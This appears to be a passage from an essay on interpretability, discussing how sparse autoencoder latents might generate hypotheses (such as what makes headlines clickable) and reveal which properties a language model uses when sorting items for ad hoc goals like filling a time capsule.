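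In one of their examples, the goal is to learn what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful. A somewhat unreliable latent does less harm here than in detection, because once it has suggested a concept, such as surprise, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise and no longer needs the latent.

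Nobody can label examples for every goal that people might invent, which makes the argument appealing for goal-derived categories. But a dictionary can't list every goal either. If there is a common flag, a researcher can look for it with labels from a few dozen goals.

Latents seem more promising for discovering which properties a model uses to sort items. A researcher could ask a model to choose things for a time capsule, then look for latents that are more active on the chosen items than on the rest. These latents might represent old, personal or small things. The model's choices would serve as the labels, so the researcher wouldn't need to know the criterion in advance. A probe trained on the same choices might predict them better, but she couldn't tell from its single direction which properties mattered.

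This could work even when the question comes after the list, because the items' activations can still contain the properties that the model will compare with the goal. But the latents would only be clues to the criterion for one goal until they passed a causal test. A different goal would need a new search.

A common membership flag might be hard to discover this way. The texts that activate the latent might mention an album, a water bottle and an old coat. Barsalou's students struggled to name such sets without a story that explained the goal, and a language model given short excerpts might do no better. It could describe the latent as "miscellaneous objects", and a researcher searching through descriptions would overlook it. The excerpts would need to be long enough to include the sentence that states the goal.
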